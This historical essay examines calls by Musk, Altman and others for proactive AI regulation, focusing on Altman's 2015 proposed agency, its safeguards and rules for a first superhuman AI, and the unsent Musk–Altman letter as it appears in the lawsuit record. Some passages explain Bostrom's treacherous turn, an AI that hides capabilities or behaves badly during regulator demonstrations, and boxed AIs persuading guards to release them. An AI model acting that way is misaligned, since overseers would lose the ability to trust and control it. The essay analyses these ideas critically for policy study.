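# Technology leaders' calls for AI regulation before harm, 2014 to 2022

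## What was being asked for, and the state of AI and its law in 2014

Between 2014 and 2022, several technology executives asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) before it did serious damage. The best known were Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. This approach is called proactive regulation, as opposed to reactive regulation, which is written after a technology has caused harm.

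Reactive regulation is the more familiar kind. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) gives the example of the Federal Railroad Administration, which the United States set up in response to trains hurting people and damaging property. Courts can hardly work any other way. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) points out that a judge can do nothing about a new technology until somebody sues, and people generally sue over injuries they have already suffered. Legislatures and agencies can act earlier, but this advantage is smaller when the technology is new. The few specialists who understand it can earn more in industry than at a regulator, and a federal rule needs so many reviews that the product may be obsolete, or may have done its damage, before the rule takes effect. Anyone who asks for proactive rules therefore has to explain why waiting would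 be worse.

### Musk, Altman and the argument they relied on

On 24 October 2014, while answering audience questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He offered no plan. Scherer found the remark striking because most of Silicon Valley's leading businessmen distrusted regulation. Bill Gates of Microsoft and Steve Wozniak of Apple voiced worries about AI in the following months, but neither asked for a law in the words Scherer quotes.

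Altman, then 29, was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, on his personal blog, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for machines more capable than humans, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In early March 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate it, writing that technology was often over-regulated but that this case was different. By 6 March a trade journalist was treating such requests as a fashion, in Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

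Neither man ran an AI laboratory at the time, although Tesla had just announced its Autopilot driver-assistance system. They founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015, nine months after Altman's post. The suspicion that AI companies ask for rules to keep out competitors therefore does not fit these first requests well.

Musk and Altman both recommended *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the summer of 2014. Musk did so on Twitter that August, and Altman in his first post. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. In a 2012 paper, he had already set out two premises about how such a machine would behave. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. According to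 the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different final goals would still seek many of the same means, such as resources, because those help with almost anything. John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), identified another premise in the book, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence on Earth simply by being first.

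Together, these premises describe a machine whose goals conflict with its makers' goals and that nobody can stop. The most important step for regulation is what Bostrom (2014) calls the treacherous turn. A weak machine of this kind has reason to hide its plans and behave well until it is strong enough to resist interference. Good behaviour in testing would then be little evidence of safety, and the first serious accident might leave nobody able to write rules. If that is right, reactive regulation cannot work for this risk, however well it worked for railways.

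The case for regulating before harm is weakest in its assumption that AI would advance quickly. If machines needed decades to go from matching people to far surpassing them, governments would see smaller failures first and could learn from them. AI researchers of the period thought a sudden jump unlikely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of first outdoing them at every task. Musk and Altman's view was roughly that even a low chance like this is rather high when the possible result is the end of human control.

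### What AI could do, and when researchers expected more

Nobody in 2014 had a machine of the kind Bostrom described. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed the field's recent successes as speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering. Altman was surprised that programs could caption photographs of complicated scenes, and that programs could beat people at video games without having seen the games before, using only the screen and the controls. He thought AI was weaker at unsupervised learning, in which a program finds structure in unlabelled data. The major advance since then came in that area. The language models behind today's chatbots learn mainly by predicting unlabelled text, and they now write essays, translate and produce working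 software on request.

Altman thought SMI was "probably still decades away", and expert opinion was not far from his. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people asked, 170 answered. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

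That sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Seventy-two of the 170 had attended a pair of Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reviewed the early surveys and found similar faults in every group except the hundred most-cited living AI authors, one of the four groups Müller and Bostrom had polled. Only 29 of the hundred replied. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2050, ten years later than the whole sample's.

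Grace and her co-authors had a better sample. They contacted researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them, or 21%, answered. Their definition was also stricter, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. But when they asked some respondents a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, the forecast was 122 years. That 77-year gap between two wordings of nearly the same question is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

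Forecast dates for human-level AI hardly moved for the rest of the decade. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported a late-2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. Some of the nearer forecasts turned out to be too cautious. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

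Researchers saw danger in AI even though their timelines were long. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave, on average, an 18% probability to an "existential catastrophe" if machines reached human level, though the most-cited researchers gave 8%. In a 2016 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, while 12% wanted less.

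### Research, codes, monitoring and rules

Research was the one request that nearly everyone in the field could agree on. The Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, which Musk attended. It released an open letter on 11 January, according to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). In the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They did not ask for a law, an agency or a limit on anyone's work.

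The longer document by Russell and his co-authors that accompanied the letter discusses law as a subject for study. The questions it raises are who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and what criteria governments should use to judge AI policies. The suggested criteria included whether officials could verify compliance and whether the policy would stifle useful technology. People could support the letter without agreeing on the answers, which helps to explain the range of signatories. They included Bostrom, Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. On 15 January, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Musk promised $10 million for research grants in the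 letter's spirit.

A call for action on AI could mean research funding, which binds nobody. It could also mean a voluntary code, a set of standards that companies may follow or ignore. Scherer's example is the cybersecurity framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014. Government monitoring goes further, because officials find out what developers are doing. Musk called this "insight" and wanted it to come before any rule. Binding rules give officials power over developers, such as the power to inspect them or order them to stop. Oversight here means that power. Musk and Altman asked for monitoring and binding rules, which the thousands of people who signed the open letter had not done.

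Binding rules can apply at different points. A development safeguard is a precaution that a company must take while it builds a system, such as keeping it on isolated computers or letting outsiders review the code. Licensing means that a company needs government permission, which can be withdrawn, before it builds or releases a system. A use-based rule applies to what people do with AI, such as face recognition by police, whatever system they use. Such a rule would do little about Bostrom's scenario, in which a system becomes dangerous in the laboratory, before anyone has put it to use.

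The usual argument against leaving precautions to the companies is that none of them can slow down alone, because competitors would overtake it, so a regulator must slow all of them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) described how developers in such a race would spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid methods of control that make a system slower or more expensive to run. This is a strong argument against voluntary codes, but it also poses a problem for any single government, since the competitor may be in another country. Musk's remark at MIT had already mentioned international as well as national oversight.

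### What the law covered

In 2014, American law dealt with AI as part of products that agencies already regulated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had issued guidance on automated cars, and Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for drones in the national airspace by 2015. The Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had been looking at high-speed trading programs for years without settling on a solution. Several states had their own laws on driverless cars or drones. No government body was responsible for AI itself, or for examining what a laboratory was building before it became a product. Scherer described this as a "regulatory vacuum".

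Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the arrangement "hopelessly piecemeal", and his examples mostly concern officials' ignorance of the technology. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars accelerated by themselves, the highway agency could not analyze the software and had to borrow engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. The same year Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it would have burdened ordinary cars already on sale that had automatic crash avoidance. Legislators had to repeal it and write another. The Nevada case is a fair warning about proactive rules, since the state acted early and misdefined what it was regulating.

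Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission, a small team of engineers and lawyers who would advise agencies, courts and legislators on robotics and AI but have no enforcement power. He wrote that creating a full enforcement body at that stage would be "deeply inadvisable", and he saw nothing yet to justify a series of specific rules about robots. His proposal, published in September 2014, a month before Musk spoke at MIT, was one of the most developed for a new federal body. Musk, and soon after him Altman, wanted a body with both expertise and power over developers.

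From 2017 other executives joined in, and several of them asked for something narrower than Musk and Altman had, namely rules on particular uses of AI. The main public statements of the period, with the open letter of 2015 for comparison, were these:

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2014 | Elon Musk | Aerospace conference, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps national and international |
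| 11 January 2015 | AI researchers and executives, Musk among them | Open letter, Future of Life Institute | More research on safe and beneficial AI; no law |
| Early March 2015 | Sam Altman | Personal blog | A new agency to watch and constrain the development of SMI |
| July 2017 | Elon Musk | National Governors Association, Rhode Island | Government insight first, then rules, then the power to halt development |
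| August 2017 | Musk and more than a hundred other founders of robotics and AI companies | Open letter to a United Nations weapons conference | Protection against lethal autonomous weapons |
| March 2018 | Elon Musk | South by Southwest festival, Texas | A public body with insight into advanced AI and oversight of it |
| July 2018 | Brad Smith, president of Microsoft | Company blog | Government regulation of facial recognition |
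| January 2020 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | Article in the *Financial Times* | Regulation in proportion to the risk of each use |
| February 2020 | Elon Musk | Twitter | Regulation of every organisation that develops advanced AI, Tesla included |

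## Altman's 2015 proposal: a new agency to watch and constrain superhuman AI

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on Wednesday 25 February 2015 and told readers that part 2 would follow the next day. Dataconomy wrote on Friday 6 March that part 2 had appeared that week, which dates it to between 2 and 6 March. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered it on the day he posted it. Altman had planned to write only part 2, on regulation, but after showing drafts to a few people he saw that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

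### Why Altman feared superhuman machines

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman argued that a machine could kill everyone without being malicious. Most goals could make use of resources people are using, so a machine that cared nothing about people either way might wipe them out in pursuit of something else. He compared this to hand-washing, in which people kill bacteria they have nothing against but don't want in the way. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in everyday terms. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often do well on their "fitness function", the measure of success developers usually give them, in ways nobody predicted. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, he thought, survival would help with many other goals.

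Altman thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He was not sure that people could survive SMI. One of his favourite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilisations, was that living things always eventually build machines that wipe them out. That explanation also requires the machines to hide, and he gave no reason why they would.

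Altman's argument about speed is less precise than its mathematical language suggests. He called progress in machine intelligence "a double exponential function" because computers and human-written programs were improving exponentially, and self-improving software would improve itself exponentially too. But multiplying two exponentials gives only a steeper exponential. If hardware and software each double every year, their combined performance grows fourfold a year and is about a million times better after ten years (4^10). A true double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), reaches a number with more than 300 digits in that time. Such growth requires the rate of improvement itself to keep multiplying, and nobody knew in 2015 whether self-improving software would behave that way.

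Altman did not claim to know either. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or might be so gradual that people would barely notice, and that SMI could be ten or a hundred years off. He suspected that human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, in which case the field could be one algorithm away. That guess has held up fairly well, since today's language models came largely from running a few general methods on far more data and hardware. He also complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a program masters something, as they had with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a government that waited for general agreement that machines were intelligent might wait a very long time.

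Altman's two posts never define SMI, which is a large gap in a proposal to regulate it. The footnote attached to the term explains only that he preferred "machine" to "artificial" because "artificial" made it sound unreal or not very good. VentureBeat had to supply its readers with a definition, machines that improve themselves and outdo people in computing power "in many capacities", but even a pocket calculator meets the second condition.

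### The agency and its five tasks

In part 2 Altman asked the US government, and all other governments, to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He worried that malevolent people could use machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, for example, and that a developer could build an SMI that behaved unpredictably. He proposed that regulation should observe progress, require safeguards during development, set operating rules for the first SMI, fund research by groups that complied, and work out how people could live alongside SMI in the long run.

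Altman wrote that the job needed a new agency because the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community over the past couple of years". He did not say how. Dataconomy took him to mean alleged abuses by American intelligence agencies and the government generally, and he was probably thinking of Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013. Altman's reason was that companies would not cooperate with the agencies they already knew, whereas Calo had wanted a robotics commission because existing agencies did not understand the technology.

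Altman did not say who would run the new agency, what it would cost or what it could do to a company that refused to comply. He also did not mention licences, which he asked for when he testified to the US Senate in 2023. He wrote that critics would be right to say his ideas were not specific enough, since he meant only to begin a conversation.

Some people objected to any agency for a single technology. Thierer, in *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation*, had answered Calo by arguing for product liability, contracts and other existing law, along with education, social pressure and self-regulation. His argument has some force against Altman's fear of deliberate misuse, because sabotaging markets or air traffic control was already a crime. It is much weaker against Altman's fear of an accident, because one on the scale he imagined could leave nobody alive to sue.

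### The SILEX precedent

Altman mentioned one precedent for a government taking control of dangerous knowledge that a private company had produced. SILEX, or Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation, enriches uranium by raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing the process in 1992, and in 1996 USEC, an American uranium company, bought the rights to develop it further, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). In June 2001 the department classified parts of the process as Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, though it acknowledged that the information was "privately generated".

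Altman therefore had his facts right, and he was also right that SILEX was the best-known example, not the only one. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, once described the case as unique and later corrected itself. A serving official recalled at least one similar decision about another laser method, and a former official remembered that the government had treated some of the private company KMS Fusion's laser-fusion work as classified in the early 1970s.

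SILEX is a much less helpful model for AI. Officials can ordinarily classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, as Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explained. The Atomic Energy Act is an exception because its definition of Restricted Data covers all information on nuclear weapons design and related subjects, whoever holds it. In theory, the government could seize a citizen's napkin sketch of a bomb. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. No court had decided whether such control over private ideas was constitutional, and the SILEX case did not settle the question because the owners chose not to contest the decision. An AI company might well contest one.

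Classifying the SILEX enrichment process also did not prevent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from later licensing General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant for it in Wilmington, North Carolina. Arms-control groups objected, including the Federation of American Scientists, which reported the decision. Classification restricted who could read about the process, but using it required a licence. If Altman wanted to prevent accidents, licensing was the more useful part of the nuclear system, but he did not ask for it.

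### How regulators would watch

Altman wanted officials to search the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. He did not say what signs they should look for. Plausible signs include very large computer purchases, unusual electricity use, and sudden, unexplained success in trading or hacking. An agency that searched for these in every country would work rather like an intelligence service, which is awkward because distrust of the intelligence services was probably his reason for wanting a new agency.

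Companies known to be working on SMI would get gentler treatment. They would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they had done it. This would let companies keep their trade secrets, and officials could recognize an alarming new capability without understanding the latest methods.

The Atomic Energy Commission had tried something similar in 1972, when it published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to tell it whenever somebody had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise on secrecy and reporting, according to Secrecy News. That duty had a clear trigger, because a process either separates isotopes or does not. Machine intelligence has no equivalent moment. A company's demonstration also shows only the least that its system can do. The staff may not have found the system's other abilities, or may prefer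 not to show them, and officials who don't know the methods cannot easily tell. If Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, the system would also have reason to perform badly.

A footnote to part 2 contains figures that could have supplied a trigger. To guess when SMI might arrive, Altman suggested assuming that a brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that the average neuron fires five times a second. Each firing sends a signal across all of that neuron's outgoing synapses, so the number of signals is

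100 trillion synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10^14 a second.

If simulating one signal takes one arithmetic operation, a computer needs 5 × 10^14 operations a second to keep up with a brain. The fastest supercomputer of early 2015, China's Tianhe-2, could perform about 3.4 × 10^16, nearly 70 times as many. If each signal takes a hundred operations, the requirement rises to 5 × 10^16 and Tianhe-2 falls a little short. Either way, the main reason SMI was "decades away" had to be algorithms, the other factor in Altman's footnote, rather than raw speed.

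Altman used the figures only to think about dates. A regulator could have used them to decide which projects to inspect, for instance by requiring any project with as much computing power as a brain to register. Counting computers is much easier than measuring intelligence, but inspectors would learn little from the count about what the computers were doing. The supercomputer Tianhe-2, for example, would have had to register even though it did not threaten anyone's survival.

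### Safeguards during development

The second task was to make accidents less likely. Altman suggested that "beyond a certain checkpoint" the law could require developers to work only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to any network. It could also require a person to intervene before each new round in which software improves itself, and outside experts to review certain parts of the code.

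Altman did not define the checkpoint, and defining it is most of the difficulty. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it catches harmless projects and may miss a small, clever one. A threshold based on abilities tracks the danger more closely, but it relies on the developer to discover and report those abilities, and by then the developer has already built the system on ordinary networked computers.

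Human approval of each round is the most interesting of the precautions because it would reduce the speed that worried Altman in part 1. For example, if a program needed an hour to produce a better version of itself, a hundred rounds would take about four days. If a person spent a day reviewing each version before the next round could start, the same hundred rounds would take about 104 days, giving people outside the laboratory more than three months to notice that something was happening.

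The review slows development more as the technology improves. With one-hour rounds, it makes development 25 times slower. With one-minute rounds, the program could finish all hundred in under two hours without review, but would still take about a hundred days with it. The temptation to cheat is therefore greatest where progress is fastest. A company could also technically comply with the rule by packing ten improvements into one "iteration". With one-hour rounds, it would then need ten reviews instead of a hundred and would finish in about two weeks.

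By the same arithmetic, a company that demonstrated its work to regulators every three months could run almost 2,200 one-hour rounds between meetings. The demonstrations would work as a warning only if the approval rule was already slowing those rounds, so the observation Altman listed first depends on a safeguard he listed second.

It is also hard to say which software counts as self-improving. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post of 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) described scientists using AI to speed up AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but noted that this was different from a system updating its own code autonomously. His 2015 rule clearly covers the autonomous system. It is unclear whether the rule covers a laboratory whose staff use one model to help build the next, which is the form self-improvement has actually taken.

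Outside code review works better for ordinary software, in which people write instructions that others can read, than for neural networks, the approach whose progress had impressed Altman. A neural network's written code can be fairly short, and most of the network's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers learned from data. Reviewers could find mistakes in the training procedure, which is worth doing, but they could not tell what the system would do by reading the numbers.

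Altman doubted that the safeguards would work for anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". He referred to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another person, who plays its guard, to let it out. Some guards have given in. Isolated computers have the same weakness, because people have to carry software in and results out. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment machinery in about 2010, by most accounts on a USB stick.

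Altman still thought the safeguards worth trying if intensive research on them began immediately, and noted that almost none of the AI work then under way would help. He also wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the approval rule because it helps only by causing delay.

### Operating rules for the first SMI

Altman's third task was to write rules for the first SMI, because he thought that what happened with it would be very important. He wanted the law to require that it cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, that it detect other SMIs under development but take no further action against them, and that it otherwise "have no effect on the world".

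Altman equated the ban on harm with the "zeroth law" of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. But Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction, so a machine that obeyed it and found a dangerous rival would have to intervene, which Altman's rule on rivals forbids. Altman's own wording covers only harm that the machine causes, so his rules avoid this contradiction without the reference to Asimov.

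The rule that the machine have no effect on the world is harder to defend, because Altman made an exception for whatever detection requires. To find a secret project on another continent, a machine might need access to networks, satellite pictures, electricity records and other people's computers. A very capable machine told to search thoroughly and otherwise leave the world alone could treat the exception as permission for nearly everything. If officials interpret the exception narrowly, the machine cannot do its job. It also cannot detect any rivals if it runs on the airgapped computers that Altman's safeguards call for.

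Detecting a rival SMI achieves nothing until somebody hears of it. Telling an official would affect the world, especially if the official then ordered a raid, but Altman presumably meant to allow such a report. The rules leave open who would deal with the rival, since the first SMI may not, and the special operating rules do not apply to the second. If SMI confers an overwhelming advantage, as Bostrom feared, the second SMI would be free to use that advantage.

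It is also unclear why a company would build the first SMI. Under Altman's rules, that system could do nothing except watch for other SMIs, so it could not cure diseases or earn money. Developers would have good reason to wait for someone else to build the first one, or to claim that their own system was not quite superhuman, which would be hard to disprove without a definition of SMI. Altman acknowledged that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules and wrote that research on this should also start immediately.

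When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman expected many AI systems to keep bad actors in check, a different future from the one he had described earlier that year. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) examined this view. It argued that if AI advanced slowly and was easy to control, there would probably be many systems of roughly equal ability, and it would help that nobody had the only one. The worry was a "hard takeoff", in which a program about as clever as a cow one month could be far beyond that the next. Rules for the first SMI matter most in a hard takeoff, while it is plausible that many AIs would keep each other in check mainly if there isn't one. Part 1 had left both possibilities open, so Altman could hold either view, but a regulator would have to decide which future to prepare for.

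### Research money and the long term

The fourth task was to provide "lots of funding" for groups that complied with the rest, especially those doing safety research. Altman suggested an amount in June 2015, in an interview at a conference held by Airbnb. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety if he were Barack Obama. That was 10,000 times what Musk had promised in January, and nearly as much as the US government spent each year on all research and development. Altman was answering an interview question rather than setting out a budget, and he did not say over how many years he would spend the money.

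Funding was the part of the plan that could attract volunteers. A university group would probably accept inspections in return for a grant, but a rich company would have less reason to. Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". However, the safeguards slow only those who obey them, and a grant does not shorten a day's review. Research money could also hasten SMI if much of it went to making systems more capable, so the preference for safety research matters more than the total amount of funding.

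Altman wrote almost nothing about the fifth task, a framework for "a safe and happy future" with SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was a merger of humans and machines, and he said nobody had to figure it out that day. He returned to the idea in *The Merge*, a post of 7 December 2017, arguing that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so the best case was probably a merger. This might involve electrodes in the brain, or people might simply become very close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merger had already begun, with phones and social media feeds directing people's attention, and that it needed worldwide coordination, which does not happen quickly. He proposed no institution to do the coordinating, so the fifth task gave an agency nothing to enforce.

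### Whether the United States would fall behind

Altman directly answered only one objection, that regulation would slow American companies and let someone else build SMI first. He did not think "a little bit of regulation" could overcome the country's huge head start and density of talent. He also asked every other government to pass similar rules but did not explain what would make them do so.

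The answer is reasonable if there really is only a little regulation. Showing officials a system a few times a year would barely delay a company, but daily review of each improvement would delay it by about a hundred days in the example above. That delay would matter little to a country several years ahead but would erase a two-month lead. The argument therefore depended on the size of the American lead, which Altman did not estimate, and would weaken as soon as a competitor came close. A foreign laboratory that started at the same point and ignored the approval rule could complete 2,500 rounds while an American one completed a hundred.

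Altman relied on investors to enforce the rules. He wrote that most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, so their money would go to groups that complied. He admitted that a "lone wolf in a garage" might build SMI but thought a large, clever and well-funded group more likely. His reasoning was sensible for Silicon Valley, which he knew well, but it does not extend to government-funded projects. Altman expected governments to outspend any private company once they took SMI seriously, so the project most in need of watching might be run by the new agency's own government.

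### Who read the drafts, and how people responded

At the end of part 2, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the posts, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in California. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and left to co-found a rival, Anthropic, which he now runs. Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky knew the arguments about AI risk well. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, and Karnofsky was building what is now Coefficient Giving. The others were Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, and Geoff Ralston, both Altman's colleagues at Y Combinator; Patrick Collison, who ran the payments company Stripe; and Matt Bush. Altman did not say what any of them had changed. The group knew start-ups and AI risk well but apparently included nobody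 from a regulator, which may be why the plan covers dangers in much more detail than legal powers.

The technology press mostly repeated the proposal. VentureBeat went through the five tasks in order and quoted Altman at length, but it misreported the first as a system for "measuring the benefit" of using or training machine intelligence, when he had wanted officials to find the groups doing so. It also suggested that he might want standards for disclosing research, though he had written that companies should not have to reveal their methods. Dataconomy left out the development safeguards and the research money. Both articles grouped him with Musk and Gates as famous people worried about AI. Neither quoted an AI researcher, a lawyer or an official on whether any of the proposal could work.

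Altman's next post, *Technology predictions*, shows that he was bothered by people who dismissed SMI as ridiculous. It lists a dozen or so confident statements that had turned out wrong, such as a British government adviser's verdict in 1956 that space travel was "utter bilge". The last entry is "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which Altman attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. The list is funny but a weak argument, because it leaves out the scoffers who had been right. The post defended the idea that SMI was possible, but not the agency, the checkpoint or the machine that may only watch.

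Part 1 impressed Musk, according to his version of events, which Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* retells in covering his lawsuit against OpenAI. In this account, Musk had already appealed to President Obama about regulating AI, without result, when he came across Altman's warning about SMI. The warning endeared Altman to him, and the two men went on to plan their own letter to the US government.

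## The planned letter to the US government and OpenAI's requests up to 2022

Altman and Musk started work on a letter to the US government in the spring of 2015, but they seem never to have sent or published it. Nearly everything known about it comes from the lawsuit Musk brought in 2024, in which he accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a non-profit. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026, when Musk testified that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Lawyers wrote much of the court record to win the case, so it matters which parts rest on emails from 2015 and which on one side's allegations nine years later.

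### What the court record establishes

In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman contacted him in March 2015, after blogging about regulation, and asked whether he would help draft an open letter to the US government about AI. The two then began writing it and approaching influential people in technology to sign. Musk later sued again in federal court. In that *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), of 5 August, his lawyers dated the approach to early March and alleged that Altman was "testing the waters" before asking Musk for money.

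In its paragraph-by-paragraph response to Musk's allegations, OpenAI (2025) admitted that Altman and Musk had prepared a letter to the US government regarding AI regulation, but denied everything else in the paragraph that mentioned it. The admission is the best evidence that the letter existed, because OpenAI contested most of what Musk alleged about Altman's conduct that year. It does not establish who had the idea, how far the drafting went or whom they approached. The alleged motive is much more doubtful. Altman had already publicly argued for regulation on his blog, and sincere support for it would explain the letter at least as well.

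According to the San Francisco complaint, Demis Hassabis told Musk in April 2015 that he had heard from several people about a letter asking the President to regulate AI. Hassabis was a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Musk defended the idea, replying, "If done well, it may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He added that without the public comfort that oversight provides, an AI might cause great harm and a ban on AI research might follow.

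This argument differs from the one in Altman's posts. Musk was writing to a competitor with a business to protect, and he assumed that people would survive the harm. After a catastrophe of the kind Bostrom described, nobody would be left to impose a ban. Musk's argument fits aircraft and medicines better, since people buy more of both when they trust the inspectors. He may well have believed both arguments, but they call for different laws. Product approvals and accident investigations would greatly increase public confidence, but they would do very little to protect people from a machine that becomes dangerous in the laboratory.

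Five days after contacting Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the AI ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Musk received an invitation to join and offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. His lawyers wrote that he came away thinking the board was a façade meant to slow down regulation. Because Google had already promised the board, the timing is weak evidence that the two events were connected.

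In both 2024 complaints, Musk's lawyers also wrongly claimed that the letter appeared on 28 October 2015. In the first, they added that more than 11,000 people had signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak. Those details belong to the Future of Life Institute's letter on research, which Russell and colleagues signed. Its web page lists that date and 11,251 signatures. Galef had announced that letter in January, two months before Musk and Altman began theirs, and it did not ask for regulation. Hassabis had signed it, so he would hardly have needed to ask Musk about it in April. By the time OpenAI answered in 2025, Musk's lawyers had removed the claim of publication from the paragraph about Musk and Altman's letter.

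### Why the laboratory came first

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Three months earlier he had written that people should fight superhuman machine intelligence. He now thought that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which might attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology on the world's behalf. "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation", he added. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an issue of the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the court file.

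Altman had proposed rules for other people to follow in March, and in May he offered, as a future developer, to obey and support whatever rules officials might write. That promise committed him to very little, since there was no AI regulation to comply with and the one document that might have prompted some was a draft he and Musk held.

Altman sent a fuller, five-point plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", starting with seven to ten people. The fifth point, reproduced by the AI news site The Decoder, was about what he called the regulation letter. He thought it best to wait until the laboratory was running, then release the letter with a message about the constraints the world needs for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk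 answered that night, "Agree on all."

In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's guide to the trial exhibits, Field took this to mean that the laboratory would write the letter. But Altman's words, "I can just release it", suggest that he already had a draft and would release it himself.

There was a sensible case for waiting, since officials would probably listen more closely to someone running a serious AI laboratory than to a start-up investor with a blog. But the letter would then have come from a developer asking for rules on its own industry, and people could have suspected it of self-interest, a suspicion that did not apply to Altman's post in March. Waiting also had a drawback by his own reasoning, since he had written that research on safeguards must begin immediately.

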